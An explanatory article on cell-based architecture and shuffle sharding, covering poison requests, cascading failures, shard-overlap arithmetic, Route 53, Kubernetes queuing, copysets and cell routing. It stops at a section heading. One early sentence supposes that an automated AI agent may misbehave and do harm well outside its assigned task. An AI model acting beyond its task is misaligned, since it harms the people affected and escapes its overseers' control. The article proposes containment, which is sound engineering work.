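# Cell-based architecture and shuffle sharding: limiting how many users one failure can harm

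## Why spare servers do not stop every failure, and what partitioning adds

Cell-based architecture and shuffle sharding are two ways of dividing a large online service so that one fault harms only some of its users. A cell is a complete, separate copy of the service that serves some of its customers. Shuffle sharding gives each customer a small subset of shared servers, and different customers' subsets overlap only partly. Engineers call the share of users or resources that one failure harms its *blast radius*. Much of the public writing on both methods comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which developed shuffle sharding while building Route 53, its service for looking up internet domain names. The same idea may apply to automated agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools without a person approving each step, because a misbehaving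 agent can do harm well outside its task.

The usual defence against failure is to keep spare servers. That works very well for some failures and not at all for others.

### Eight workers that serve everyone

AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* starts with a service that has eight workers. A worker is a unit that serves requests, such as a server, a queue or a database, and any of the eight can serve any customer. If a disk failure takes down one worker, the other seven absorb its work, and each carries about 14% more load. The service needs little spare capacity, and most customers notice nothing.

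Now suppose that one customer's request happens to trigger a bug that crashes or disables every worker that tries to process it. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* calls this a "poison request."

1. The request reaches a worker, and the worker crashes.
2. The caller gets no answer, so its software tries again, as client software normally should.
3. The service has stopped using the dead worker and sends the retry to a healthy one, which crashes too.
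4. After eight attempts no worker is left, and every customer has lost service.

Spare machines only delay the failure. With sixteen workers instead of eight, the caller needs sixteen attempts to make them all fail, because the extra eight run the same code with the same bug. Limiting how many requests each customer may send doesn't help much either, since one request per worker is enough.

Overload can cause the same collapse without any bug. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines a cascading failure as one that grows through positive feedback, and gives the example of two clusters of servers. Cluster A handles 1,000 requests per second. When cluster B fails, its traffic moves to A, which now receives 1,200. A's servers run out of resources and start to crash, and A's rate of successful requests drops well below 1,000, so the service loses more than the share of traffic B was handling.

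Retries add to the load. In another of Google's examples, a server can handle 10,000 requests per second and rejects the rest. If 10,100 new requests arrive each second, the 100 rejected ones are retried a second later, raising the total to 10,200, and the excess keeps growing. Once servers start crashing, the load has to fall well below the level at which the crashes began. A service that ran normally at 10,000 requests per second and began crashing at 11,000 will almost certainly not recover at 9,000, because most of its servers are down. If a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

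AWS considers buying more servers a losing strategy against deliberate floods of traffic, because each added server costs thousands of dollars, while an attacker with hijacked computers can add fake clients for pennies.

### Bulkheads and fixed shards

A single hole can sink a ship whose hull is one open space, so shipbuilders divide the hull with watertight walls, called bulkheads. A breach then floods only one compartment. AWS uses this design as a model for software, as does Google in a chapter on designing systems for resilience.

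The simplest bulkhead divides the eight workers into four fixed shards of two. A fixed shard is a group of workers that serves one set of customers and shares no worker with any other group. When a poison request crashes one worker, the caller retries and the request crashes the other worker in the shard, but it cannot reach the remaining six. A quarter of the customers lose service, instead of all of them as in the undivided fleet.

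Splitting the fleet into pairs requires more spare capacity. When one worker in a pair breaks for an ordinary reason, its partner must carry double its normal load, so each worker can normally run at no more than half its capacity. In the undivided fleet of eight, each worker could run at seven eighths and the fleet could still handle the loss of one machine. Partitioning also doesn't help the customers who share a shard with the sender of the poison request.

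### Shuffle shards and cells

A shuffle shard is the subset of workers assigned to one customer, which may partly overlap other customers' subsets. In AWS's example with eight workers, a "rainbow" customer has workers one and four, and a "rose" customer has workers one and eight. Rainbow sends a poison request and loses both of its workers. Rose also loses worker one, but its software retries on worker eight and gets an answer. Only customers with the same pair as rainbow, one of 28 possible pairs, lose service altogether.

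Shuffle sharding depends on customers' software retrying failed requests. In the undivided fleet, retries spread the harmful request from worker to worker. With shuffle sharding, the sender's retries can reach only two workers, so customers who share one of those workers can safely retry on their other one. A customer whose software gives up after the first error benefits much less.

Cells isolate more of the system than either kind of shard. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) defines a cell as a complete workload with everything it needs to operate independently, including its own database, and advises capping its size. A thin shared layer, the *cell router*, uses a *partition key*, such as a customer number, to send each request to a cell. Cells share nothing except this router, whereas the workers in fixed shards may all depend on one database. With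 ten equally loaded cells, a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

That independence is why AWS distinguishes cells from shuffle shards. Shuffle shards share workers by design. If two cells shared a worker, its crash would hurt both, so the cells would no longer be independent. AWS therefore allows shuffle sharding within a cell but not across cells. It also warns that shuffle sharding is harder for components that store data. Usage is looser in practice. A slide in the AWS talk *Transforming monoliths with cell-based architecture* (Begg and Kang, 2025) illustrates shuffle sharding with customers spread over boxes labelled as cells.

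Google's closest counterpart to a cell is the "failure domain", one of several equivalent and completely independent copies of a system. But Google expects any one copy to be able to stand in for the whole system during an outage, at reduced capacity, while AWS writes that it did not design cells for this. AWS's caution makes sense for the failures described so far, because a cell that takes over a crashed cell's customers may also receive the request that crashed it. Whole cells could then fail one after another, as the eight workers did.

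### Control plane and data plane

Large services also separate their parts by function. The *data plane* does the everyday work, such as running a virtual server or reading and writing a disk. The *control plane* creates, changes and moves the resources that do this work. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, to launch one virtual server the control plane must find a physical machine with room, attach a network connection and a disk, issue credentials and set security rules. Because the control plane has so many parts, it is statistically more likely to fail than the data plane.

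In a service built from cells, the control plane creates new cells, assigns customers to them and gives the router each customer's cell assignment. AWS recommends a design in which the router and the cells keep working from the last instructions they received if the control plane goes down. Existing customers keep their service, though new ones may not be able to join. A wrong instruction from the control plane could still affect every cell, because the control plane needs access to all of them.

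### Three sources of trouble

Online services fail for three broad reasons: broken infrastructure, harmful requests or load, and bad changes. Bad changes include faulty software releases and mistaken settings. Hilton (2017), a reliability engineer at Google, counts new releases among the most common causes of outages and reports that Google now assumes any release may contain a bug. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a study of availability data from web, cloud and gaming services, attributes most cloud failures to configuration errors, followed by overloads and network issues. Configuration errors are also by far the most common cause of outages that span several regions. Not every configuration error is a recent change, since a wrong setting can go unnoticed for months, but the finding suggests that the widest outages seldom begin with a broken machine.

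AWS came to a similar view through its Availability Zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies and core networks. *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, a post on Amazon technology chief Werner Vogels's blog, All Things Distributed, describes how AWS designed the zones for physical redundancy and then found that they could also contain software errors. AWS engineers began to release new versions and configuration changes one zone at a time. With cells, engineers apply the same practice on a smaller scale. They release a change in *waves*, to one group of cells at a time, and watch for harm before releasing it to the next group.

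The table applies these definitions to eight workers arranged in four ways. Its percentages are calculated by assuming that customers are spread evenly, and are not measurements.

| Trouble | Undivided fleet | Four fixed shards | Shuffle shards of two | Four cells of two workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker breaks | The other seven absorb its work | Its partner absorbs its work | Customers retry on their other worker | The other worker in the cell absorbs its work |
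| One customer sends a poison request or a flood | 100% of customers | 25% | About 4% (one pair in 28); the rest retry | 25% |
| A bad change goes to all workers at once | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A bad change goes to two workers and stops there | Any customer, on about a quarter of requests | 25%, if the two form a shard | About 4%; the rest retry | 25%, if the two form a cell |

Partitioning does not help in the third row, because the engineers' own action reaches every partition. In the last row, its benefit depends on what the faulty version does. If that version only returns errors, an undivided fleet with good retries may do better than a fleet of cells. If it damages stored data, a cell limits the exposure to its own customers, while a shared database exposes everyone.

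Cells do not replace spare capacity when infrastructure breaks on a large scale. In an AWS example, three zones each contain four cells, and no cell spans zones. If one zone fails, its four cells go down and a third of the customers lose service, unless the operator has paid for replicas elsewhere. Begg and Kang say designers should combine the two, using zones for redundancy and cells to divide the system into compartments.

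### The basic trade

Dividing a service into ten cells does not necessarily make it ten times safer. AWS itself raises the objection that a system with *n* cells will have *n* times as many failures, each with 1/*n* of the impact, so overall availability should stay the same. Suppose a service with 10,000 customers fails once a year for two hours, causing 20,000 customer-hours of downtime. If it is split into ten cells, and each cell fails as often and for as long as the whole service did, there will be ten failures a year, each affecting 1,000 customers for two hours, for the same total of 20,000 customer-hours.

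Partitioning replaces a few total outages with many small ones. If each cell is down for a fraction *p* of the time, the average share of customers without service is *p*, however many cells there are. The variance of that share, which measures how much it varies around the average, is *p*(1 − *p*) for an undivided service and *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for *n* cells that fail independently.

If ten cells are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is one in 10³⁰. That is implausibly low, because real services also suffer *correlated failures*, in which several components fail together from one cause. If ρ is the correlation between any two cells, the variance becomes *p*(1 − *p*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]. At a correlation of 0.1, no number of cells can bring the variance below a tenth of its undivided value, and at a correlation of 1, dividing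 the service does not reduce the variance at all.

The objection also assumes that each cell fails as often as the whole service did before it was divided. That may be roughly right for an operator's mistake inside one cell, but it is wrong for a poison request. If a customer sends one such request a year, the undivided service goes down once a year. With ten cells, only one cell goes down each year, so the expected harm falls by a factor of ten.

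AWS has further reasons to expect fewer failures. Because a cell has a maximum size, engineers can test it at that size and past its breaking point, which is impractical for a very large undivided service. Growth is therefore less likely to cause unexpected problems. Engineers can also try a new release on one cell and withdraw it as soon as a problem appears. AWS also expects failures to be shorter, because a cell has fewer machines to examine and repair, and its known size makes recovery more predictable. These arguments from design are sensible, but AWS gives no outage counts to support them, and it lists added complexity, which can itself cause failures, as a disadvantage.

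AWS also asks its readers whether they would rather have every customer see 5% of requests fail, or 5% of customers see all of them fail. If customers send similar amounts of traffic, the two are equal by the usual measure of availability, successful requests divided by total requests, but customers experience them very differently. In the first case, if failures strike at random, one retry cuts the failure rate from 5% to 0.25%, which people may hardly notice. Without retries, however, a web page that needs twenty successful requests would fail to load properly about 64% of the time, for everyone. In the second case, retries don't help the affected 5% of customers, but the other 95% see no failures. AWS leaves the choice to the designer. In a cascade, however, a mild failure for everyone isn't possible, and the alternative to losing one cell is losing the whole service.

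## The arithmetic of overlapping shards

In AWS's example of eight workers, a poison request cuts off one customer in 28. That figure comes from counting combinations. The number of ways to choose *k* workers from *n*, when their order doesn't matter, is

C(*n*, *k*) = *n*! / (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)

where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For two workers out of eight, this gives (8 × 7) / 2 = 28.

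If a service deals each customer a random shard, the probability that two customers share exactly *j* workers is

P(*j*) = C(*k*, *j*) × C(*n* − *k*, *k* − *j*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The first factor counts the ways to pick the *j* shared workers from one customer's *k*. The second counts the ways to fill the rest of the other customer's shard with workers that the first customer doesn't have. Of the 28 possible pairs of workers, one is the same as a given customer's pair, 2 × 6 = 12 share one worker with it, and 15 share none.

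Large overlaps become rare as the fleet grows. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, gives figures for a cluster of its Mimir database where each customer has four of 50 partitions (separate queues of incoming data). There are about 230,000 ways to choose the four. The table compares Grafana's probabilities with the counts for eight workers.

| Workers shared | 8 workers, 2 per customer | 8 workers, 4 per customer | 50 partitions, 4 per customer |
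|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 28 | 1 of 70 | 71% |
| 1 | 12 of 28 | 16 of 70 | 26% |
| 2 | 1 of 28 | 36 of 70 | 2.7% |
| 3 | – | 16 of 70 | 0.08% |
| 4 | – | 1 of 70 | 0.0004% |

### Retries and spare capacity

AWS suggests giving each customer as many workers as its software will try. Three retries after the first attempt is a common setting, so a customer could have four workers.

With four of eight workers per customer, a poison request disables half the fleet. Of the 70 possible shards, 53 lose at least half their workers: 36 lose two, 16 lose three, and the sender's own loses all four. Total loss is still rarer than with two workers per customer, affecting one shard in 70 instead of one in 28. If the workers damaged data instead of crashing, sharing even one of them could be enough to harm a customer.

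The other customers' share of failed requests depends on how often their software retries. Suppose each request goes to a random worker in the customer's shard, and each retry goes to a different worker in the same shard. When *f* of *n* workers are down, the average share of requests that still fail after *r* attempts is C(*f*, *r*) / C(*n*, *r*).

| Attempts per request | 2 workers per customer, 2 down | 4 workers per customer, 4 down |
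|---|---|---|
| 1 (no retry) | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 21% |
| 3 | – | 7.1% |
| 4 | – | 1.4% |

Without retries, shuffle shards of two fail a quarter of all requests, the same as fixed shards of two, but they spread those failures over 13 of every 28 customers instead of 7. Shuffle shards of four do even worse without retries, and they beat shuffle shards of two only with all three retries.

Retries after a failure also add load to the remaining workers. If every possible shard carries the same traffic and customers spread their requests evenly over whichever of their workers are still running, then when one worker breaks for an ordinary reason, the other seven share its work equally, as they would in an undivided fleet. With fixed pairs, the broken worker's partner would take on all of its work and carry double the load.

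A poison request requires more spare capacity. With two workers per customer, the six survivors carry the traffic of 27 shards, and each one's load rises by 29%. With four workers per customer, the four survivors carry the traffic of 69 shards, and each one's load rises by 97%. In the four-worker case, the survivors overload too unless workers normally run at no more than about half their capacity, which is the same limit that applies to fixed pairs.

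### Where 56 and 1,680 come from

AWS's earlier blog post on shuffle sharding instead gives 56 possible shards for two workers out of eight, and an impact of 1/1,680 for four out of eight. The 56 is 8 × 7 and the 1,680 is 8 × 7 × 6 × 5. These products count "one and four" and "four and one" as different choices, but a customer gets the same workers either way, so the right figures are 28 shards and an impact of 1/70.

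The mistake matters more for larger shards. It overstates the number of combinations by a factor of two when each customer has two workers and by a factor of 24 when each has four.

The post's opening comparison with card games originally contained the same mistake, giving 7 million possible four-card hands. A later correction changed this to 300,000 and explained that the first figure counted permutations instead of combinations, but it left the figures for workers unchanged. AWS's later article on Route 53 gives the correct 28, but *AWS Route 53 Shuffle Sharding Uses Randomness To Reduce Failure Impact* (Bhayani, 2026) gives 56 again.

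### Assignment by hashing

A service can compute a customer's shard from the customer's name each time, or it can assign the shard once and store it. Infima, AWS's open-source library for shuffle sharding, offers both methods, under the names stateless and stateful.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, uses the stateless method to protect the server that receives its commands. Here the workers are queues in which requests wait their turn. Kubernetes' *KEP-1040* (2019), the design proposal for this feature, describes how the server deals each source of requests a "hand" of queues. With eight queues, numbered 0 to 7, and a hand of two, the procedure works like this:

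1. The server passes the sender's identifier through a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Suppose the number is 45.
2. It divides 45 by 8, which gives 5 with a remainder of 5. The remainder picks the first queue, number 5.
3. Seven queues are left: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The server divides the previous result, 5, by 7, and the remainder is again 5. Counting from zero, entry 5 in the list is queue 6.
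4. The sender's hand is queues 5 and 6. The server puts the new request in whichever of them has less work waiting.

A sender whose hash is 46 gets queue 6 and then queue 5, which is the same hand in a different order. The procedure has 56 outcomes, but each pair comes up twice, so there are 28 distinct hands. The Kubernetes count for its own example, about 5.4 billion combinations of six queues out of 128, is correct. The last step also serves the purpose of a retry, because the server itself directs requests away from a queue that another sender has filled.

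Hashing needs no central record, so any machine, or even the customer's own software, can find a customer's shard by itself. But hashing can give two customers the same shard. A Mimir cluster with 1,000 customers would have 499,500 pairs of customers and 230,300 possible shards, so if shards were assigned at random, about two pairs would have identical shards.

Random assignment also loads the workers unevenly, as Grafana Labs warns. In the same cluster, each partition would serve 80 customers on average, with a standard deviation of nearly nine, and the busiest of the 50 would probably serve close to 100. The imbalance will be greater if some customers send much more data than others.

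Growing the fleet creates another difficulty. If the Kubernetes procedure had nine queues instead of eight, it would divide by 9 and then by 8, and most senders would get a new hand. This hardly matters for queues that hold requests only briefly, but in a database it would mean moving most customers' data.

*Shuffle sharding and zone awareness* (pracucci, tomwilkie and pstibrany, 2020) proposed a method that avoids most of this movement in Cortex, an open-source database for monitoring data. Each server holds several positions on a ring of numbers. The customer's identifier sets the starting point of a random number generator, and each number it produces picks out a place on the ring, and so a server. If the customer already has that server, Cortex moves clockwise to the next one the customer doesn't have. A new server takes over only some positions on the ring, so most data stays where it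 is.

Cortex had previously given each customer a run of neighbouring servers on the ring. With eight servers at one position each, runs of two would produce only eight different pairs, so customers would overlap far more than with random choices. pracucci and colleagues tested the new method and found that the overlaps between customers were very close to the theoretical distribution.

### Assignment that checks for overlap

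With Infima's stateful method, the service picks a random shard for each customer and picks again if it overlaps too much with any shard already in use. The service must store every assignment, but the operator can guarantee a limit on the overlap between any two customers. In an AWS example, each customer gets four of 20 workers, and no two customers share more than two.

There are C(20, 4) = 4,845 ways to choose four workers from 20, but far fewer of these shards can be used if no two customers may share three or more workers. Each shard contains four different groups of three workers, and no group can appear in more than one customer's shard. The fleet has only C(20, 3) = 1,140 such groups, so it can serve at most 1,140 / 4 = 285 customers under this rule.

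Infima can also spread each shard over several Availability Zones. If eight workers are split evenly between two zones, and each customer gets two workers from each zone, the number of possible shards falls from 70 to 6 × 6 = 36. A customer's poison request then cuts off one shard in 36 instead of one in 70, but every customer still has two workers if a whole zone fails.

### How many domains fit into Route 53

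Route 53 uses a similar rule on a much larger scale. AWS divided the service's capacity into 2,048 virtual name servers, which answer queries about domains. It can move these virtual servers between physical machines. Each domain gets four, and there are C(2048, 4), or about 730 billion, possible combinations, so every domain can have its own. AWS also ensures that no two customers' domains share more than two servers. If an attack overwhelms one domain's four servers, every other domain has at least two left. AWS can also identify the domain under attack and move it to capacity reserved for attacks.

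AWS's *A Case Study in Global Fault Isolation* adds that the name servers form four groups, each under a different internet ending such as .com or .org. Every domain receives one server from each group, and AWS checks each new domain's combination against those of all earlier domains.

The overlap rule allows only a small fraction of the 730 billion possible combinations to be in use together. As in the example with 20 workers, no two domains may share three servers. There are C(2048, 3), or about 1.43 billion, groups of three servers, and each domain uses up four of them. The rule therefore allows at most about 357 million domains, or roughly one for every 2,000 possible combinations.

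Taking one server from each group further lowers the maximum number of domains. Assuming the four groups are of equal size, each has 512 servers. Two domains with the same servers in the first three groups would break the rule, so there can be no more domains than ways to choose those three servers, which is 512³, or about 134 million.

A simple formula can reach this ceiling. With the servers in each group numbered from 0 to 511, a domain can take any one server from each of the first three groups. Its server in the fourth group is the sum of those three numbers, or the remainder after dividing by 512 if the sum is larger than 511. Two domains that share any three servers must also share the fourth, so different combinations never share more than two. A service that picks combinations at random and rejects those that share more than two servers with an earlier one may run out before reaching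 the ceiling.

Random assignment would work well for a long time, though. Under the equal-groups assumption there are about 69 billion combinations, and each existing domain rules out its own combination and the 2,044 that differ from it by one server. With a million domains in place, only about 3% of new random combinations would break the rule.

The groups also ensure that every domain would keep three of its four servers if all 512 servers in one group went down. If AWS instead picked each domain's four servers at random from the whole fleet, losing the same 512 would leave about 0.4% of domains with none.

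Customers can opt out of some of this separation. AWS's *Configuring white-label name servers* explains how a customer can reuse one set of four name servers for several of its own domains. An attack on one of those domains would then affect the others.

### Several troublemakers, or a bad change

If *f* workers are down and customers are spread evenly over all possible shards, the share of customers who have lost every worker in their shard is C(*f*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

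| Workers down, out of 8 | 2 per customer | 4 per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 21% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 36% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 54% | 21% |
| 7 | 75% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

In a large fleet, the formula is approximately (*f*/*n*)^*k*. If a tenth of the servers are down, about 1% of customers assigned two servers lose both, and about 0.01% of those assigned four lose all four.

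If a bad change reaches every worker, shuffle sharding gives no protection, and the formula gives 100% for any *k* (bottom row of the table). Shuffle sharding also protects less as the number of harmful customers rises.

In the columns, shards of four look safer for any given number of broken workers, but each harmful customer then breaks four workers instead of two. If two customers with independent random shards both send poison requests, an average of 16% of shards lose all their workers when each shard has two. With shards of four, the average is 26%, because the two customers together usually disable at least six of the eight workers. With four fixed shards, it would be 44%. In this small fleet, shards of four are therefore better than shards of two against one harmful customer but worse against two.

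The same reversal appears in larger fleets, but with more troublemakers. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* tabulates the chance that heavy senders, which it calls elephants, between them fill every queue in a light sender's hand. These are some of its figures, rounded:

| Queues per sender | Queues in total | 1 heavy sender | 4 heavy senders | 16 heavy senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 32 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 11% | 99% |
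| 10 | 64 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.05% | 50% |
| 8 | 64 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05% | 36% |
| 8 | 128 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0003% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 1,024 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00005% |

With 64 queues, a hand of ten is about 34 times safer than a hand of eight against one heavy sender, but clearly worse against sixteen. A figure such as one in 5.4 billion is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many customers misbehave at once. Adding queues helps in every column but uses more memory.

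Kubernetes warns administrators to choose carefully what counts as a single source of requests, because one faulty source can also count as many. Many users can work in one namespace, a named section of the system. If the server deals hands by username, but the faulty software runs under many usernames in the same namespace, its traffic spreads over all the queues. Sixteen such usernames would put the light senders in the last column of the table, although there is only one fault.

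### When machines break at random

Shuffle sharding does not reduce the average harm from random hardware failures. Suppose that two of eight workers break for unrelated reasons. With four fixed shards of two workers each, both broken workers belong to the same shard in 4 of the 28 possible cases. A quarter of customers lose service in those cases and none do in the others, so the average loss is 1/28 of customers. With shuffle shards, if customers are spread evenly across all 28 pairs, every such failure cuts off the 1/28 of customers assigned to the broken pair.

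| Cause | Four fixed shards | 28 shuffle shards |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's poison request | 25% of customers, every time | 3.6%, every time |
| Two random machine failures | 25%, one time in seven | 3.6%, every time |

The expected loss in the second row is the same for both, since 1/7 × 1/4 = 1/28. This holds for any fleet. If *f* of *n* machines fail at random, every group of *k* machines has the same chance of failing entirely, C(*f*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), so the average loss doesn't depend on which groups the service uses. Shuffle sharding changes only the pattern, from an occasional large loss to a regular small one.

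Shuffle sharding does better in the first row because a poison request takes down every worker in the sender's shard, rather than random workers. With fixed shards, both machines of one shard therefore fail together every time, which would be rare if failures were random.

### Why stored data may call for fewer combinations

An operator who worries mainly about random failures could reasonably prefer fixed shards, since in the second row they leave everyone unharmed six times out of seven. Cidon, Rumble and colleagues (2013) make essentially this argument for stored data in *Copysets*.

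Some storage systems cut data into chunks and keep three copies of each chunk on different machines. A chunk is lost only if all three machines fail, and researchers call such a group of three a copyset. When a system with millions of chunks places the copies at random, almost any three machines may form a copyset, so almost any three simultaneous failures destroy some chunk. *Copysets and Chainsets* (2014), a post on the blog Hacking, Distributed, describes this as a fatal drawback of random placement, because in a big enough cluster the failure of even a small percentage of machines is almost certain to lose data.

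Power cuts produce such failures. According to Cidon and colleagues, a data centre loses power once or twice a year, and typically 0.5–1% of the machines don't come back. They calculated the probability of losing data when 1% of 5,000 machines fail together. In RAMCloud, a storage system developed at Stanford, it is 99.99% if copies are placed at random and 0.15% if they are placed only within fixed groups of three. With the settings Facebook used for its own storage clusters, limiting the number of groups reduces the probability from 22.8% to 0.78%.

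Using very few groups limits how many machines can help rebuild one after an ordinary breakdown. If each machine shares data with only two others, only those two can help. The researchers therefore look for the fewest groups that still give each machine a chosen number of partners. In their example with nine machines, each with four partners, random placement turns 54 of the 84 possible groups of three into copysets. If three machines fail, the chance of losing data is 64%. Six well-chosen groups also give every machine four partners but reduce that chance to 7%.

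Any two of those six groups share at most one machine. Combinatorial design theory studies how to arrange groups under such limits on overlap. It grew out of mathematical puzzles and became a formal field in the 1930s through the planning of agricultural experiments. Route 53's rule poses the same kind of problem with a limit of two, but AWS wants as many combinations as possible within that limit, while Cidon and colleagues want only as many as recovery needs.

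Recovery is much faster when machines have more partners. On a test cluster of 39 machines, rebuilding one machine's 100 GB under the researchers' scheme took 642 seconds when each machine had an average of four partners, and 128 seconds when the average was about 24.

As with the workers, the average amount of data lost is the same under either scheme. Cidon and colleagues estimate that with one power cut a year, a 5,000-machine RAMCloud cluster with random placement would lose about 344 MB each time. With fixed groups it would lose data once in 625 years, but would then lose about 64 GB. That averages only about 100 MB a year, compared with 344 MB for random placement. The equality follows from the same argument as for random worker failures, so the gap probably comes from how the estimate counts a server's data.

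If two schemes have the same average loss, the choice between them depends on the fixed cost of an incident. Suppose each incident costs a fixed amount *F*, plus *c* for every unit of data lost. The expected cost is then *F* × (probability of an incident) + *c* × (expected loss). The second term is the same for both schemes, so when *F* is large, the operator should want fewer incidents. An engineering lead at Facebook told the researchers that he preferred fewer incidents because finding and restoring even one missing block takes a lot of work. Luiz André Barroso of Google told them that some providers prefer frequent small losses, which avoid sudden surges of rebuilding work, while services that can't function with even a small part of their data missing prefer rare large ones.

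AWS can be right to recommend many combinations and Cidon and colleagues right to recommend few, because they address different failures. AWS wants to limit harm that starts with one customer's requests and spreads across that customer's shard, so more combinations mean fewer other customers are harmed. Cidon and colleagues are concerned with machines that fail regardless of who uses them, in systems where losing even one chunk of data is a serious problem. A service that faces both dangers has to decide which is more common and which kind of loss it can bear. It may also choose differently for the servers that answer requests and the machines that store data.

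Shuffle sharding can still help a database if the alternative is to spread every customer's data over every machine. Grafana Labs' *How shuffle sharding in Cortex leads to better scalability and more isolation* (2021) describes this situation. Cortex can read or write a piece of data only when most copies are available, so without sharding, losing two servers can interrupt service for all customers. Suppose a cluster has 50 servers, each customer's data is on four of them, and a customer loses service when any two of its four fail. If two random servers fail, only customers with data on both are affected, which is (4 × 3) / (50 × 49), or about 0.5%, of customers on average. Each customer's data then sits on few combinations of machines, as Cidon and colleagues recommend, while the customers as a group use many, as AWS recommends. With 1,000 customers, though, each such double failure would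 still interrupt service for about five of them on average.

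## How a service is divided into cells

The share of customers harmed by a failure is much easier to calculate for cells than for shuffle shards. Each customer belongs to exactly one cell, so a failure in one of 20 equal cells harms 5% of customers. The main difficulty is keeping the cells separate as the service grows.

Most of what engineers have published about cells is advice. AWS first published its guidance in September 2023, and writes that its own teams had used cells for more than a decade. The guidance is therefore good evidence of what a very large operator does and which problems it met often enough to write down. It is weak evidence of how well cells work, because it gives no outage counts. AWS also sells many of the components it suggests. Its statement that an outage across several cells should be about as unlikely as one across several Regions (its geographically separate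 groups of data centres) is a design goal, not a measured rate.

### The path of one request

Suppose that a service has 20 cells, numbered 0 to 19, and that customer 48,213 asks for a list of recent orders.

1. The customer's software sends the request to the service's single public address, where the cell router receives it.
2. The router reads the partition key, in this case the customer number, and ignores the rest of the request.
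3. It checks a short list of exceptions, finds none for this customer, and looks up the number in its map. The map gives cell 13.
4. The router passes the request to cell 13, whose servers read the orders from the cell's own database and reply.

If cell 13 is down, the last step fails and the customer gets an error. The other 19 cells should be unaffected, but that depends on how engineers build the router. If requests for cell 13 wait in the same queue as all the others, they can use up the router's connections and block traffic to the healthy cells. AWS therefore recommends keeping the dispatch of requests to each cell separate.

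The router can take several forms. An operator can give each customer its own domain name and point it at the right cell, which keeps the router out of the path of requests. A gateway can instead look up each customer in a database, but then every request depends on that database. In a reference design from AWS, the routing layer answers with a redirect, and the customer's software then connects directly to the cell.

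AWS's *Guidance for a Cell-Based Architecture for Amazon EKS*, written for its Kubernetes service, places each cell in one Availability Zone and divides traffic between cells by preset weights rather than by a partition key. A customer's retries could therefore carry a poison request into another cell. The cells may also use databases that span several zones. This design protects well against the loss of a zone, but much less against a harmful customer or damaged data.

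### Choosing a partition key

AWS advises choosing a key that follows the "grain of the service", meaning the natural way its work divides. The key should also appear in most requests, so the router can find it easily.

For an online shop, the customer number is a good key because nearly every request concerns one customer. The product number would be a poor key because an order for five products could need five cells and would fail if any of them were down. With products spread at random over 20 cells, one failed cell would break about 23% of such orders (1 − 0.95⁵), compared with 5% if the customer number were the key.

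Some requests need data from more than one cell, whichever key is used to divide the service. A report on all of the shop's sales, for example, has to collect data from every cell. AWS accepts a small number of these requests but suggests sending them back through the router, so that cells never call each other directly.

A very large customer can outgrow its cell. In AWS's example, a cell can handle 10,000 transactions per second and a single customer starts to exceed this. Adding more cells doesn't help, because all traffic with the same customer number goes to the same cell. AWS suggests adding a second value to the key. The shop could combine the customer number with a warehouse number, so that one customer's warehouses may be in different cells.

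The operator can also give a large customer its own cell. AWS writes that a surprising number of customers are willing to pay for this. If one dedicated cell is too small, the customer needs several, and the router may have to collect answers from all of them, which makes the router more complicated.

### Four ways to map customers to cells

The router needs a rule that maps each partition key to a cell. AWS compares four such rules without recommending one. The third column shows figures calculated for a service that grows from 20 equal cells to 21.

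| Method | What the router stores | Customers who move when the 21st cell opens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | One entry per customer | Only those the operator chooses | A large table that the router cannot do without |
| Ranges | One entry per range of keys | Those in the ranges the operator reassigns | Several heavy customers may fall in one range |
| Modulo | The number of cells | About 95% | Almost everyone moves |
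| Consistent hashing | A small, fairly stable set of positions or buckets | About 5% | Some cells may receive more keys than others |

A full table gives the operator the most control. With ten million customers and 16 bytes per entry, it takes up 160 megabytes, which fits easily in a server's memory but lengthens the router's start-up. New entries must also be available to the router as soon as the control plane writes them, because a customer may send a request immediately after signing up.

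Ranges shrink the table. Customers 1 to 500,000 might go to cell 0, the next 500,000 to cell 1, and so on.

Modulo mapping divides a hash of the key by the number of cells and uses the remainder to choose a cell, much as Kubernetes picks a sender's first queue. The router stores almost nothing, but adding a cell changes most remainders. When a service goes from 20 cells to 21, only 20 of every 420 consecutive hash values keep the same remainder, so about 95% of customers would have to move, along with their data. AWS lists avoiding overloaded cells as an advantage of this method, but that holds only if customers are of similar size, because cells with equal numbers of customers can still receive very different amounts of traffic.

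Consistent hashing is a family of methods that move few keys when the number of cells changes. Cortex's ring of servers works this way. AWS describes a two-step variant. The router first uses modulo mapping to assign each customer to one of a fixed number of buckets, say 20,000, and then looks up the bucket's cell in a small table. With 20 cells, each has 1,000 buckets. To add a 21st cell, the operator reassigns about 48 buckets from each existing cell, which moves fewer than 5% of customers.

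AWS recommends supplementing any routing rule with an *override table*, a short list of exceptions that sends particular keys to particular cells. A full table needs no separate list because the operator can edit any entry. Engineers use overrides for testing, unusually heavy customers and quarantine. If customer 48,213 keeps crashing cell 13, an operator can use an override to move that customer to a cell with no other customers so that cell 13 can recover.

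When the service stores data, sending a customer to the quarantine cell leaves their orders behind in cell 13. Until someone copies the orders over, the quarantine cell can only return errors or empty lists. That may be acceptable in an emergency, because it harms only the customer who was causing the trouble.

### A simple router and its last known map

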